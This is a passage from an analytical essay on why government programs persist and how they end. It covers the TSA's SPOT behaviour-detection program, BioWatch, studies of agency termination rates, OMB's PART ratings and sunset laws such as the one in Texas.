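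### Closing costs and legal defaults

Ending a program usually costs money before it saves any. If a program costs $50 million a year and closing it requires $60 million in severance and cancelled contracts, closure adds $10 million to the first year's spending. The government has saved $40 million overall by the end of the second year, but by then the minister who made the decision may have a different job. A rational government would also count the closing costs, as Carpenter and Lewis's politician does. The problem arises when the person deciding bears those costs and a successor gets the savings.

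The law also helps these programs continue, because policies normally stay in place unless enough people agree to change them. If repeal needs the consent of two legislative chambers and a president, and each has an independent 50% chance of supporting it, repeal passes 12.5% of the time. If the same three, with the same opinions, had to agree to keep the program, it would survive only 12.5% of the time. The Barnett formula, which adjusts public spending in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, began in 1978 as a temporary measure and stayed in use for decades without anyone having to argue that it was the best formula.

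Uncertainty about who will gain can protect the status quo even under simple majority rule. Coate and Morris credit this argument to the economists Raquel Fernandez and Dani Rodrik. Suppose that closing a program would make 60 of 100 voters better off by 2 and 40 worse off by 4, and nobody knows in advance which group they will be in. Each voter expects to lose 0.4 on average (0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 4), so all 100 vote against closure. Had the government closed the program anyway, the 60 winners would have voted to keep it closed. (In this example the program was worth keeping overall. With slightly different numbers and a few voters who know they will win, the same thing can happen to a closure that benefits society.)

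### Money already spent

A sunk cost can't be recovered, so it shouldn't affect whether to continue. Escalation of commitment is the tendency to put more into a failing course of action because of what one has already invested. In *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, Staw (1976) had business students play an executive dividing research money between parts of a company. Some chose a division themselves and then learned that it had done badly. Others inherited a bad choice from someone else. Students who had made the bad choice gave that division about $13 million of the next $20 million, while those who had inherited it gave about $9 million. Staw interpreted this as people spending more to justify their earlier decision.

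The experiment has a poor replication record. Białek and colleagues repeated it in 2021 with 365 participants and found no escalation; people invested more in the more promising projects. Schultze and Schulz-Hardt got mixed results in 2022. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), a preregistered study, reports partial support.

There is better evidence for the broader idea that past spending affects choices. A meta-analysis of 98 effect sizes found a clear effect, but its size depended on whether people were deciding to use something they had paid for or to invest further in something unfinished. Only the second decision resembles renewing a program's budget. Some of the experiments also did not separate how much people had spent from how close they were to finishing. When experimenters varied these separately, being close to completion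 had a robust effect and the money spent had none.

Escalation probably helps explain why programs persist, but it deserves limited weight. An oversight program also has no end point to approach, though a study of the program does, and officials may find it hard to cut a budget when results are due next year.

### Control of the evidence, and blame

An agency usually holds the data about its own program. It chooses what to record, whether to commission a study, and who sees the results. This control can protect a program even when no one is dishonest. If the agency never records how often its judgements are wrong, critics can say only that the program is unproven, and under the legal default an unproven program continues. Peters and Nagel give a military example in *Zombie Ideas*. American defence planners have believed since the Second World War that strategic bombing can substitute for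 ground troops, and reliable evidence is missing partly because believers failed to carry out objective assessments.

DeLeon proposed giving agencies internal incentives to evaluate their programs and end the deficient ones. That is difficult when the evaluators' colleagues would lose their jobs if the evaluation were honest, so it helps if the staff can move to other positions.

Safety programs have an additional protection, because whoever ends one will be blamed for the next disaster. Suppose a program does nothing to prevent a disaster that has a 5% chance of happening each year. Closing it would save money, but few voters would notice. A minister who closes it and stays in politics for four more years has a 19% chance of seeing the disaster happen in that time, and the closure will look like the cause even though it didn't change the odds. A minister who keeps the program faces the same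 risk but can say that every precaution was in place.

Fear of blame is a convincing explanation, but the evidence for it is only indirect. In the experiments for *Behavioral Evidence for Waste-Free, Personal and Interpersonal, Sunk Cost Effects*, participants persisted more when they believed their partner could see their decision, though the researchers had not predicted this. *The Never-Ending Drug War* (2012) applies prospect theory, in which people weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, to US drug policy. It treats the perceived risks of ending the drug war as an obstacle that economic arguments alone don't remove. Neither work measures how much fear of blame affects a decision about a safety program. Blame can also end a program. In Carpenter and Lewis's model, a visible failure is what leads politicians to close an agency, so fear of blame probably protects a program best before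 a visible failure occurs.

### SPOT: behaviour detection at US airports

TSA, the airport screening agency, began testing the Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques (SPOT) program in October 2003, basing it partly on the methods of the Israeli airline El Al. Officers watched passengers waiting at checkpoints, usually for less than 30 seconds each, and gave them points for behaviour or appearance that suggested stress, fear or deception. Officers questioned passengers with enough points, patted them down and searched their bags, which took 13 minutes on average. They called the police if a passenger then gained more points or if they found something like a forged passport.

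TSA's pilot at several New England airports tested whether the agency could run the program, not whether the program found dangerous people. TSA then sent specialist officers to airports around the country in fiscal year 2007, and their number grew almost fifteen-fold between March 2007 and July 2009. GAO reported in May 2010 that TSA had expanded the program without first validating the science behind it. GAO also found no measures of whether the program was improving security. TSA said that nobody had ever rigorously validated a large screening program of this type, but that lack of evidence was a reason to test the program before hiring 3,000 people.

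At this stage GAO asked for better evidence rather than cuts, and the Department of Homeland Security, TSA's parent department, generally agreed. Meanwhile, TSA spent $203 million on SPOT in fiscal 2010, $196 million in 2011 and $202 million in 2012.

The department had already commissioned a validation study, which appeared in April 2011. It compared passengers officers selected using SPOT's points with passengers selected at random. The study found that SPOT was 4 to 52 times as likely as random selection to identify a high-risk passenger, depending on the measure. "High-risk" meant outcomes such as carrying a fraudulent document or being arrested, and none of the study's outcomes was a terrorist plot.

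GAO went through the study for its second audit, in November 2013, and found several ways in which the comparison favoured SPOT or muddled the result:

- The officers knew which passengers were which, and may have searched the random ones less carefully.
- Passengers selected by SPOT began their search with points already on their record, while random passengers began with few or none. Both needed the same total before officers called the police, so the SPOT group was far more likely to meet a police officer and therefore to be arrested.
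- TSA collected 61% of the data on random passengers between July and September 2010, but only 33% of the SPOT data. Differences between summer travellers and others could have affected the comparison.
- Some officers didn't select at random. At one airport they called out whatever number came to mind, such as "seven", and picked the seventh passenger.

The contractor running the study sent monitors to 17 of its 43 airports, and nine of those visits came in the last two months. In 2010, GAO had recommended an independent panel of experts, and the department convened one, which met for one day. The panel's members did not see the list of indicators, the data or the full final report because of TSA's security concerns, and several felt that this hampered their work. The department later cited the panel's agreement as support for the study.

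GAO also reviewed four meta-analyses of outside research, which together covered more than 400 studies over 60 years. They found that people correctly identify deception from behaviour about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. One of the meta-analyses found that trained people such as police officers did no better than anyone else. If an observer is 54% accurate with both liars and truthful people, the observer's suspicion multiplies the odds that someone is lying by 0.54/0.46, or about 1.17. If one passenger in a million were a terrorist, and an officer were this accurate at spotting them, the chance that a passenger the officer suspected was a terrorist would be about 1.2 in a million.

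A small 2010 study of a similar program at an airport in another country came closer to SPOT's setting. Passengers selected for their behaviour were more likely to be sent on for further questioning than passengers selected at random, but the difference disappeared when they were compared with passengers of similar appearance. The researchers attributed the earlier result more to profiling than to behaviour. TSA also faced complaints about profiling, and it fired a manager at Newark after one investigation.

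SPOT's operating records showed little sign of success. At 49 airports in fiscal 2011 and 2012, officers referred about 61,000 passengers for extra screening. They passed 8,700 of these passengers to the police, who arrested 365, or 0.6% of the 61,000. The recorded reasons for arrest included outstanding warrants, drugs and immigration offences. At least 76 of the 2,199 officers were not connected with any referral in those two years.

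None of this proves that SPOT failed. GAO reanalysed the validation data and found that 20 of 41 indicators were more common among passengers who turned out to be low-risk on at least one measure. But the database was unreliable, partly because it accepted only eight behaviours per passenger when officers were looking for 94 signs. GAO concluded that the results could not be used to determine whether the indicators work. After ten years and about $900 million in spending, the program still had not been usefully tested.

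GAO recommended that TSA limit further funding until it had scientifically valid evidence. The department refused, saying that GAO had changed the statistical methods, overlooked unpublished research, and relied on studies of situations unlike an airport. GAO replied that it had reproduced the contractor's analysis with the contractor's own methods before extending it, and that it had read the research officials supplied, including a classified review. It added that some of the published studies covered high-stakes situations, such as police interviews with an accused murderer.

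The department's other argument was that removing one layer of airport security might weaken the others, so SPOT should keep its current funding while TSA improved it. GAO replied that TSA had never measured what SPOT added to the other layers, so nobody could say what would happen without it. The department also said that SPOT looked for emotions such as fear and did not try to identify liars or terrorists, although TSA's strategic plan had said that behaviour detection must be dedicated to "finding individuals with the intent to do harm". Lowering a program's goal makes it harder to show that the program has failed, which fits DeLeon's dynamic conservatism.

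Congress was more receptive to the findings, which GAO had asked it to consider. In March 2015 it withheld $25 million from TSA's headquarters until the agency reported its evidence. According to GAO, TSA delivered a report in August 2015, cut the list of indicators from 94 to 36, and hired a contractor to search for supporting research. In 2017 TSA gave GAO 178 sources. GAO found that 175 of them were not valid evidence for any specific indicator and that the other three supported eight of the 36 indicators.

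TSA ended the stand-alone program in fiscal 2017, ten years after national deployment and seven after the first critical audit. It eliminated the program's job title but moved about 2,660 screeners and $196 million to ordinary checkpoint work, where passenger numbers were rising. TSA still had its revised list of indicators, and GAO continued to advise limiting funding for behaviour detection.

The causes can't be separated cleanly, but some fit the record better than others. TSA's control of the evidence has the most support, since the agency ran the data collection and decided what the experts could see. The program's cost was also spread thinly, at $398 million in fiscal 2011 and 2012, or 31 cents for each of the roughly 1.3 billion passengers who went through SPOT airports. The officers, whose pay and benefits averaged at least $66,000 a year, had a clear incentive to keep the program,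 but GAO describes no lobbying campaign by them, so it's unclear how much that incentive mattered. The difficulty of closing the program also seems to have played a part. TSA gave it up when it had other work for the staff, and its officials called GAO's recommendation one of several factors in the decision.

### BioWatch: detecting germs in the air

The Department of Homeland Security also runs BioWatch, which is harder to test. The program began in 2003 and is a network of air samplers in American cities, intended to detect germs such as anthrax after an attacker releases them. Workers collect the filters by hand and take them to laboratories, so a warning can take 12 to 36 hours.

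The department spent years developing an automated version of BioWatch and cancelled it in 2014 because of doubts about its cost and performance. In 2015 the auditors who had examined SPOT reported that the department lacked reliable information about what the existing network could detect. The department had never set technical requirements for judging whether the network was good enough. BioWatch was still operating in 2021, while the department looked for a replacement.

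The old system continued by default because it needed only the next year's budget, while the new one needed fresh approval, didn't get it, and was cancelled. Patience is easier to justify here than with SPOT, because a machine that detects anthrax in a laboratory has a sound basis, and the uncertainty is about how well it works across a city. Nobody can release anthrax in a station to find out, but the department could write down what the network has to detect, and how quickly, without testing anything.

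### When keeping a program is reasonable

Some persistence is good policy, because people won't spend years learning a specialised job, and companies won't build systems to comply with a rule, if the job or rule may disappear after one bad year. In the invented example of the firm and the subsidy, moving into sector B and back out costs the firm 4 units, which is as much as it gains from one period of subsidised production in B instead of A. A government that often reverses its decisions can waste a lot of money even if each decision looks right at the time. The legal default in favour of existing programs partly protects against this.

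A lack of evidence is also different from evidence of failure. Peters and Nagel think many policy ideas survive long after they should have been abandoned, but they concede that it is difficult to say any idea has unequivocally failed. Break-even reasoning can justify keeping a program that will probably not work, if it is meant to prevent a very costly disaster.

These arguments support SPOT less than they might seem to. Between January 2006 and October 2010, TSA recorded about 248,000 SPOT referrals, or some 51,000 a year, at airports that by 2011 were handling around 650 million passengers a year. That is roughly one referral for every 13,000 passengers. If officers could pick out attackers only as well as the research suggests, SPOT would have caught roughly one attacker in 11,000, even if the search always found the weapon. Defending the program requires believing either that officers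 were far better than the people in those 400 studies or that the program deterred attackers. Deterrence is possible, and arrest figures wouldn't show it. But it depends on attackers believing that officers can spot them, and GAO had published its doubts in 2010.

TSA could also have spent less while it waited for evidence. In its 2012 plan for measuring the program, TSA said it would need at least three more years before it could begin to report on effectiveness. At about $200 million a year, that meant another $600 million. Keeping the officers at a randomly chosen quarter of the airports would have cost perhaps $50 million a year. It would also have preserved the expertise in case the program turned out to work, and given TSA the comparison group that its first study lacked.

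## How often public programs end, and what predicts it

SPOT ran for ten years after its national launch, and BioWatch was still operating after eighteen. Cases like these make public programs look almost impossible to end, and until the 1970s most political scientists thought roughly the same of government agencies. Kaufman (1976) tried to check this in *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* by comparing the agencies inside US executive departments in 1923 with those in 1973. Of the 421 agencies in the sample, only 27 (6%) no longer existed by 1973.

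That figure is much too low, because only 175 of the 421 agencies existed in 1923 and could have counted as closed. The 27 closures are 15% of those 175. Any agency created after 1923 counts as a survivor if it was still open in 1973, but appears on neither of Kaufman's lists if it closed before then. Suppose a government created 100 agencies in 1930 and then closed 2% of those remaining each year. About 42 would be left in 1973, and Kaufman would have counted 42 agencies and no closures. Lewis adds that Kaufman left out agencies outside the executive departments, which may be less secure.

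Lewis avoided the problem by following agencies year by year. The *United States Government Manual* lists abolished agencies in an appendix, so Lewis could include those created and abolished between any two dates. The list covers 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997. Lewis reports that 62% had ended by the close of 1997, but the article's own counts, 251 of 426, give 59%. Carpenter and Lewis later corrected the list and removed temporary agencies and two courts, which left 227 endings among 398 agencies, or 57%.

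### Why the totals differ so much

Much of the difference comes from what each researcher counts as an ending. Kuipers and colleagues ranked twelve studies by how readily their definitions count a change as an ending. The strictest, by Muiris MacCarthaigh, recorded endings for 37% of Irish public bodies over about 90 years. At the other extreme, a British study recorded endings for 109 of 153 agencies, or 71%, in 23 years. It counted an agency as ended when its governance structure ended, even if much of the work continued.

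Greasley and Hanretty (2014), in *Credibility and Agency Termination Under Parliamentarism*, also used a broad definition of termination that included mergers and replacements. They studied 723 British public bodies that work at arm's length from ministers, and counted 420 endings between 1985 and 2008. One was the Apple and Pear Research Council, which the government dissolved in 2003 after giving its work to the Horticultural Development Council. Because the work continued, this would hardly count as a termination in the narrow sense.

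Greasley and Hanretty counted this way because they wanted to know whether an independent agency makes a government's promises believable, and an agency's reputation can disappear in a merger even if its duties continue. But their figure of 58% is far too high as an estimate of how often governments stop doing things.

Kuipers and colleagues calculated yearly rates by dividing each study's total by the number of years it covered, which gives 1.2% a year for Lewis's 52-year study. This understates the risk because it counts years when some agencies didn't exist. An agency created in 1990, for example, could have ended only in the last few years of the study. A government needs to know the hazard rate, which is the chance that an agency ends in a given year if it has survived until then. Lewis's data contain 251 endings over 6,550 agency-years (one agency existing for one year), an average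 hazard rate of 3.8%, or about three times the figure in the review. The same correction raises the British rate from 2.5% to 7.4%.

| Study | What it followed | Ended | Average hazard rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaufman | US departmental agencies open in 1923 | 27 of 175 (15%) | 0.3% |
| Carpenter and Lewis | US agencies created 1946–1997, without temporary ones | 227 of 398 (57%) | 3.6% |
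| Lewis | US agencies created 1946–1997 | 251 of 426 (59%) | 3.8% |
| Greasley and Hanretty | British arm's length bodies, 1985–2008 | 420 of 723 (58%) | 7.4% |

These rates are for agencies, and programs often outlast the agencies that run them. Lewis notes that when the US government closes an agency, it usually transfers the functions to another one, as Congress did with much of the Interstate Commerce Commission's work, so the chance that an agency and its work both end in a given year is well below 3.8%. But these studies would not count a program that ended while its agency stayed open.

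### Who holds power

The best-supported predictor of whether a US agency ends is a change in the president's party. Lewis found that an agency's hazard rate for termination was about 67% higher in years when the president and the president in office at its creation were from opposite parties. Agencies that Congress created by statute were also about half as likely to end as those created by executive action, since a president can't close them alone.

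The largest effect comes when one party has unified control of government at an agency's creation and the other party later gains it. Lewis says this raises the hazard of termination by 236%, but that figure seems to come from adding the separate percentage increases together. In Lewis's model, a coefficient b multiplies the hazard by e^b, so the coefficients should be added before they are converted. They are −0.14 for an unfriendly House, 0.41 for an unfriendly president, 0.56 for unified government and 0.75 for the combination of all three. These sum to 1.58, which means a hazard about 4.9 times as high.

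Even that comparison is a little artificial, because its baseline is an agency with a friendly president and a friendly House under divided government. For an agency born under unified control, the natural comparison is with a government its own party still controls. Unified government then applies to both cases and cancels out, leaving 1.02, a hazard about 2.8 times as high. That is still a very large difference for something unrelated to the quality of an agency's work.

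Divided government, in which different parties hold Congress and the presidency, seems to protect agencies. Lewis found that it roughly halved an agency's risk of termination, and Carpenter and Lewis found that this risk was over 60% higher under unified government. The two results come from nearly the same data, so they aren't independent. Carpenter and Lewis's result was no longer statistically significant when they measured politicians' policy preferences instead of their parties.

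Carpenter and Lewis argue that a president and Congress from the same party agree more easily on everything, including closures. But closures also happen under divided government. Congress closed the Interstate Commerce Commission, the Bureau of Mines and its own Office of Technology Assessment in or around 1995, when Republicans held Congress and a Democrat was president.

Party turnover predicts abolition less well in Britain. Greasley and Hanretty expected it to matter more there, because a new British government usually controls Parliament and can abolish any public body it wants to. They measured the left-right distance between the government that created each body and the one in power, and found that it had almost no effect on whether the body was abolished. The parties may keep bodies that their opponents created because they expect to alternate in office. Or the bodies may adapt to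 new ministers well enough that abolishing them would gain nothing.

*The politics of agency death* (James, Petrovsky and colleagues, 2016) studied British executive agencies, which deliver services for ministers and which Greasley and Hanretty had left out. It found that ministers tended to end agencies that earlier ministers had created, especially those that got a lot of media attention. This fits ministers who want to be seen making changes, and they may be as keen to replace a colleague's agency as an opponent's.

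Regulators were less likely to be abolished than most public bodies. Greasley and Hanretty found that their risk of abolition at any given time was about half that of bodies set up to represent consumers or other groups. They think governments hesitate to abolish a regulator because companies then doubt that the rules will last. This gives advisory bodies less protection, since companies don't base investments on their advice.

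### Age, deficits and size

Carpenter and Lewis's learning model predicts that an agency's risk of closure peaks and then falls, but the timing of the peak is uncertain. It comes about five years after an agency's creation in their unadjusted graph, and between five and twelve years in the curves they fitted to the data. They conclude that twelve years is the best estimate.

They also tried a version that estimated a separate risk for each of the first 20 years and made few assumptions about how risk changes with age. Early risk was highest in years two and five, which were statistically indistinguishable. The odds of closure in year five were about twice those in year one, but a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. Risk was clearly lower in several later years than in year five, although the estimate for year 19 was about as high. The safest reading is that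 new agencies have at most a short initial period of low risk, and that risk is generally lower after the first decade.

The hazard rate may fall with age because the weakest agencies have already ended, so a falling rate doesn't prove that age protects an agency. Protecting a failing agency for 20 years would not by itself make it as likely to survive as a successful one.

Carpenter and Lewis found that US agencies were less likely to be closed when deficits were large. They attribute this to governments short of cash putting off the upfront costs of closure, which can include deals with the agency's supporters. The long-term savings can also be tiny. In 1996, Republicans wanted to abolish the Department of Energy, but its programs would have continued elsewhere. Its secretary, Hazel O'Leary, cited an earlier official estimate that closure would save only $3.5 million, from eliminating the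 secretary's office and staff.

The size of the deficit effect is easy to misread because the summary table gives the unit of the budget surplus only as "1995 dollars", while the text makes clear that it is billions of dollars. The coefficient is 0.004, so a $100 billion improvement in the budget raises the hazard of closure by about 50% (a factor of e^0.4). The largest deficit in the data was $310 billion. Recent US deficits are far larger even after inflation, and applying the coefficient to a $1 trillion deficit would absurdly imply that agency closures almost stop.

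Another possible explanation for the pattern is that governments with surpluses create big new agencies that absorb old ones, as when the Drug Enforcement Administration replaced four law enforcement agencies. Carpenter and Lewis checked this by accounting for the number of new agencies each year. The deficit effect shrank, and in one of their three models it was no longer significant.

In Britain, Greasley and Hanretty concluded that heavily indebted governments end more agencies, especially if they are left-wing. Their coefficients imply that extra debt worth five percentage points of national income (about one standard deviation) raises a five-year-old agency's hazard of being ended by only about 6% under a government of average ideology, and by nearly 20% under a clearly left-wing one. For very young and older agencies, extra debt lowers the hazard. Neither country's figures support the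 idea that a budget crisis reliably leads governments to end agencies, let alone the bad ones.

There is little evidence on whether larger public bodies are less likely to be ended. Lewis used a separate line in the federal budget as a rough sign that an agency was large. Agencies with their own line had a hazard of termination about 13% lower than those without, but the margin of error runs from 33% lower to 12% higher. The agencies' actual budgets had no clear effect either. The larger kinds of British body, which have their own staff and spending, had a little over half the hazard of advisory committees, but they also differ in law and purpose, so size may not be the reason.

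### Whether failing agencies end sooner

None of these predictors measures whether an agency does its job. James and colleagues could measure this because British executive agencies work to published targets. Agencies that did worse against their targets were no more likely to end. When agencies were replaced, the new ones performed no better than the old ones.

This is the most direct evidence on the question, and it is discouraging, but targets are an imperfect measure of performance. An agency may negotiate easy targets, or meet them all while failing at something more important. The study also used the very broad definition of an ending described above. If ministers often reorganise agencies for reasons unrelated to performance, those reorganisations could obscure a smaller number of closures that did follow poor results.

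Some closures did follow failure. Congress abolished the Federal Home Loan Bank Board in 1989 after many of the savings institutions it oversaw collapsed. In Britain, a parliamentary committee criticised the head of the National Lottery's regulator in 1997, who resigned the next year after a libel case between two bidders for the lottery licence. The new Labour government replaced the regulator with a commission. A critical review preceded the end of the Apple and Pear Research Council, though its industry was also shrinking. Each case involved a visible failure or a formal review, as Carpenter and Lewis's theory would predict. The two did not test that prediction across all agencies, but they suggest that someone could do so by collecting data on scandals and hearings.

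A government can damage oversight without closing an agency, as Britain did with the Food Standards Agency. It created the agency in 2000, after a decade of food scares had destroyed much of the public's trust in the agriculture ministry. In 2010 the press reported that a new government might abolish it. The agency kept its food safety work but lost responsibility for food labelling and for checking that food is what its seller claims. Both the National Audit Office and the chair of a parliamentary committee linked a later scandal over horse meat sold as beef in ready meals to the 2010 changes. The link is plausible but unproven, since an intact agency might also have missed the horse meat.

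### PART: scoring every federal program

The United States made an unusually thorough attempt to connect programs' budgets to their performance. From 2002, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) graded federal programs with the Program Assessment Rating Tool (PART), which had about 25 questions, plus extra ones for particular types of program. OMB examiners answered the questions in consultation with program officials. By 2007 they had graded 1,011 programs, covering about 96% of the federal budget, according to OMB's *Performance Improvement Initiative*.

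Each program received four scores out of 100, which OMB combined using fixed weights:

| Section | Weight |
|---|---|
| Purpose and design | 20% |
| Strategic planning | 10% |
| Management | 20% |
| Results | 50% |

A total of 85 or more earned the rating "Effective", 70 to 84 "Moderately Effective", 50 to 69 "Adequate" and less than 50 "Ineffective". Programs without acceptable measures or data generally received "Results Not Demonstrated" whatever their total. That category was a good idea because it distinguished missing evidence from evidence of failure. But the weights were generous enough that a program could be rated "Adequate" even if acceptable measures and data showed that it achieved nothing, since perfect scores for purpose, planning and management and zero for results gave a total of 50.

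In 2002, half of the 234 graded programs were rated "Results Not Demonstrated" and 5% were rated "Ineffective". By 2007 those shares had fallen to 19% and 3%. OMB took this as evidence that programs were improving, and some no doubt were. But agencies could also raise their ratings by writing clearer goals and plans, and the later totals included hundreds of programs that had not been graded in 2002.

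Scores did affect the president's budget requests. In *Assessing Performance Budgeting at OMB*, Gilmour and Lewis (2005) found that ten extra points went with a proposed budget change for fiscal 2005 that was about 4 to 5 percentage points more favourable. Examiners may have given high scores to programs the White House already liked, so Gilmour and Lewis also looked at programs graded twice, whose political standing had presumably stayed the same. A ten-point improvement in the score still went with about the same gain. The test is imperfect because most regrading happened at a program's own request.

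Among newly graded programs, the score for purpose and design was strongly related to proposed budgets, while the score for results, which OMB had weighted most heavily, had almost no relationship to them. Among programs graded the year before, results mattered somewhat, but still less than purpose. One question in the purpose section asked whether a program addressed "a specific and existing problem, interest, or need", and a Republican and a Democrat could easily answer that differently. OMB had dropped an even more political question from an early draft, about whether the federal government should be doing the work at all.

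In the group graded twice, scores affected the proposed budgets of small programs more than those of large ones. Ten extra points raised the proposed budget of a program costing under $75 million by about 13%, and that of one costing over $500 million by less than 1%. The newly graded group didn't show a clear difference by size. Even programs with the same low score could receive very different budget proposals. Veterans Compensation and a program that reimbursed states for jailing some immigrants both scored 15 out of 100. The president proposed a 16% increase for the veterans' program and no funding for the other, but Congress kept funding both.

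Proposed cuts take effect only if Congress agrees. None of the first 234 programs dropped out of Gilmour and Lewis's sample because it was eliminated the following year. OMB admitted in *Performance Improvement Initiative* that Congress made limited use of the PART ratings. In 2007 Senator Wayne Allard proposed cutting 10% from every "Ineffective" program in a large health, labour and education bill. Senator Tom Harkin objected that PART graded programs on how Congress had designed them and how agencies managed them, as well as on whether they worked. The amendment did not pass.

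Harkin had a point, because if a program scores badly due to a confused law, cutting its budget by a tenth doesn't fix the law. OMB itself said that a low score might justify more money if the program lacked the means to do its job. But his objection is a reason to examine each low-scoring program, and the ratings didn't lead Congress to do much of that either.

For 2008, OMB reported that ending seven low-performing programs had saved $156 million and that cuts to six others had saved $1.12 billion. OMB also said that no decision rested purely on performance. The seven programs cost about $22 million each on average and made up 0.7% of the programs graded under PART. OMB described this as more success than before. But without a count of how many programs would have ended anyway, seven endings are weak evidence that PART made endings more common, though it may have helped decide which programs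 ended. The next administration abandoned PART.

### A closure, a survival and cancelled grants

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to advise it on the effects of new technology. After Republicans won Congress in 1994, their leaders ended the office's funding and presented this as a way to trim Congress's own budget. The office closed before PART existed, and not because of a bad evaluation. Carpenter and Lewis write that many Republicans resented its move into subjects such as health care, which they thought lay outside its original job. Democrats had tolerated that expansion while they were in charge. The law creating the office stayed in force, so it still existed legally but had no staff or money.

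House Republican leaders also wanted to end the National Endowment for the Arts. The endowment survived, although its budget fell from about $162 million to $99 million in a single year. It was more controversial than the technology office and cost several times as much, but it gave grants to arts councils and theatres in every state, whose supporters could complain to their own members of Congress. The technology office mainly served members of Congress, and the new majority didn't want its work.

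Two cases can't show why one body survived, but the contrast fits the theory that policies last when people have come to depend on them. It also suggests that oversight programs used only by the government may be easier to end. An office that gives ministers or legislators technical advice may have few outside defenders, even if the advice is good, because each member of the public benefits only a little and most will never have heard of the office.

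The US government's cancellation of research grants in 2025 involved even less assessment of results. In April the National Science Foundation said it was ending awards that no longer matched its priorities, such as those for work on diversity and misinformation. The National Institutes of Health cancelled many grants on similar grounds, often with standard letters. In June a federal judge ruled hundreds of the health grant cancellations illegal because the agency had not properly explained them. In August the Supreme Court allowed the cancellations to take effect while the case continued, mainly because it thought claims for the money belonged in a different court.

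The announced test for cancelling projects was whether they matched current priorities, which does not show whether they worked. A new government is entitled to change what it funds, and some of the cancelled projects may have been poor, but stopping studies partway through destroyed some of the evidence that would have shown which ones. If a three-year trial stops after two years, the government has paid most of the cost and may never learn whether the treatment worked.

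Very little of this would appear in the survival studies. Both funding agencies stayed open with the same names and legal duties, so Lewis's method would record no endings.

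## Laws that expire unless renewed

A sunset clause sets a date on which a law or a public body expires unless the legislature renews it. This reverses the usual default, in which a program continues until enough people agree to end it. In 1789 Thomas Jefferson suggested that every law should last only 19 years. James Madison objected that property rights would become uncertain every time a deadline approached. Supporters and critics still mostly argue along these lines.

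### From the date to the vote

Texas has one of the most complete systems for this. Since 1977, most state agencies there have had an expiry date, usually 12 years away. About two years before that date, the agency writes a report on itself. Staff of the Sunset Advisory Commission, which has ten legislators and two members of the public, then examine the agency and publish recommendations. The commission holds a hearing and votes on its own recommendations, which a legislator turns into a bill to continue, change or merge the agency. If the bill passes, the agency usually gets another 12 years. If the legislature does nothing, the agency has a year to wind up its affairs and then closes.

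A plain sunset clause only sets an expiry date and requires a vote to renew the law. In *Good Policymaking in the Age of AI*, Frazier thinks this suits emergencies such as pandemics, because people accept sweeping powers more readily if they know when those powers will end. For other laws, the clause can tie expiry to an evaluation by setting a trial period, the criteria legislators will use, and the number of votes they need for an extension. Without those additions, legislators have to vote by the expiry date to keep the law, but nobody has to check first whether it worked.

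Some expiry dates have almost no effect. The US Congress usually passes one law that authorises spending on a program for several years and another each year that provides the money. When the first law lapses, Congress can keep funding the program through the second. According to the National Taxpayers Union's *Reform Legislation Would Help Sunset Outdated Federal Programs*, the Congressional Budget Office found about 457 programs in this position in fiscal 2025. They received nearly $500 billion, and the oldest lapsed authorisation had expired in 1980. Veterans' health care has long been the largest of these programs. An expiry date matters much more if it ends the legal power to run the program as well as the permission to fund it.

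### What Texas and other states got from their reviews

The National Taxpayers Union, which campaigns for lower taxes and wants a federal version of the Texas law, reports that Texas has abolished 42 agencies (7%) and consolidated 54 others (9%) out of roughly 600 reviewed. About five in six reviews therefore led to neither outcome. The 600 almost certainly counts many agencies more than once, since only about 130 are subject to review and each is reviewed about every 12 years.

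If Texas had about 130 such agencies throughout the 48 years after 1977, the 96 abolitions and mergers come to about 1.5% of agencies a year. Lewis's figure for US federal agencies, which have no general sunset law, was 3.8%. The comparison is rough because Lewis followed newly created agencies, which are more likely to end than old ones, and the Texas count covers only endings that came through a sunset review. These figures give no sign that sunset reviews end agencies unusually often, but they don't show that the reviews protect agencies either.

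The group also credits the commission with more than $1.1 billion in savings and extra revenue since 1985, or about $17 for every $1 spent on it. The commission keeps this tally, mostly from forecasts that officials made when each bill passed, and has an obvious interest in a large total. Because the total includes extra revenue, raising a licence fee can increase it as much as closing an office. Even if the total is accurate, it averages about $27 million a year, less than 0.02% of the more than $150 billion the state now spends annually.

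This makes it very hard to study whether sunset laws reduce state spending. If a researcher compared the budgets of states with and without them, any effect would be much smaller than the ordinary yearly change in tax receipts. If the study did find a large fall in spending, the more likely explanation would be that thrifty states had adopted sunset laws. The reviews may still be worth their cost because they lead to many changes in how agencies run, but those changes are a reason to review agencies regularly, with or without an expiry date.

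Colorado passed the first modern state law of this kind in 1976, and about 36 states had one within five years or so. By 1990, when the political scientist Richard Kearney surveyed the states, about a dozen had repealed or suspended theirs. The reviews took a lot of staff time and money, and they closed few agencies, most of them minor. Hearings also attracted lobbyists, particularly from licensed occupations defending the boards that kept competitors out. A legislator who voted to close a board would anger everyone it licensed and save the public very little.

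Making programs expire by default helps only if legislators are willing to let some of them expire. A well-organised group can usually win a renewal vote, and the same advantage protects programs without sunset clauses.

A renewal bill can also become a bargaining chip, as one did in Texas in 2017. The legislature's regular session ended without a bill to continue the Texas Medical Board and four other licensing boards, although nobody had proposed that the state stop licensing doctors. Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick had used the bill as leverage to get a special session on unrelated subjects, including which toilets transgender people could use. Governor Greg Abbott called the session and listed 19 other subjects to take up after the renewal, and the boards survived.

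Two years later, legislators failed to agree on a bill about the state's plumbing board, which then faced abolition. Abbott kept it open with emergency powers dating from Hurricane Harvey, arguing that the state needed plumbers to recover from the storm, and the legislature renewed the board in 2021. In both cases, an agency faced abolition for reasons that had little to do with its work, and politicians had to find a way around the deadline.

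The Federal Agency Sunset Commission Act, a bill in Congress, would extend the idea to the whole federal government. A 13-member commission would review every agency at least once every 12 years, and an agency would close after its review unless Congress voted to keep it. The federal inventory lists 3,963 programs, excluding defence and foreign aid. To examine each program once in 12 years, the commission would have to review about 330 a year, or more than one every working day, so most reviews would have to be superficial.

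### Phone records: a failed program that lapsed

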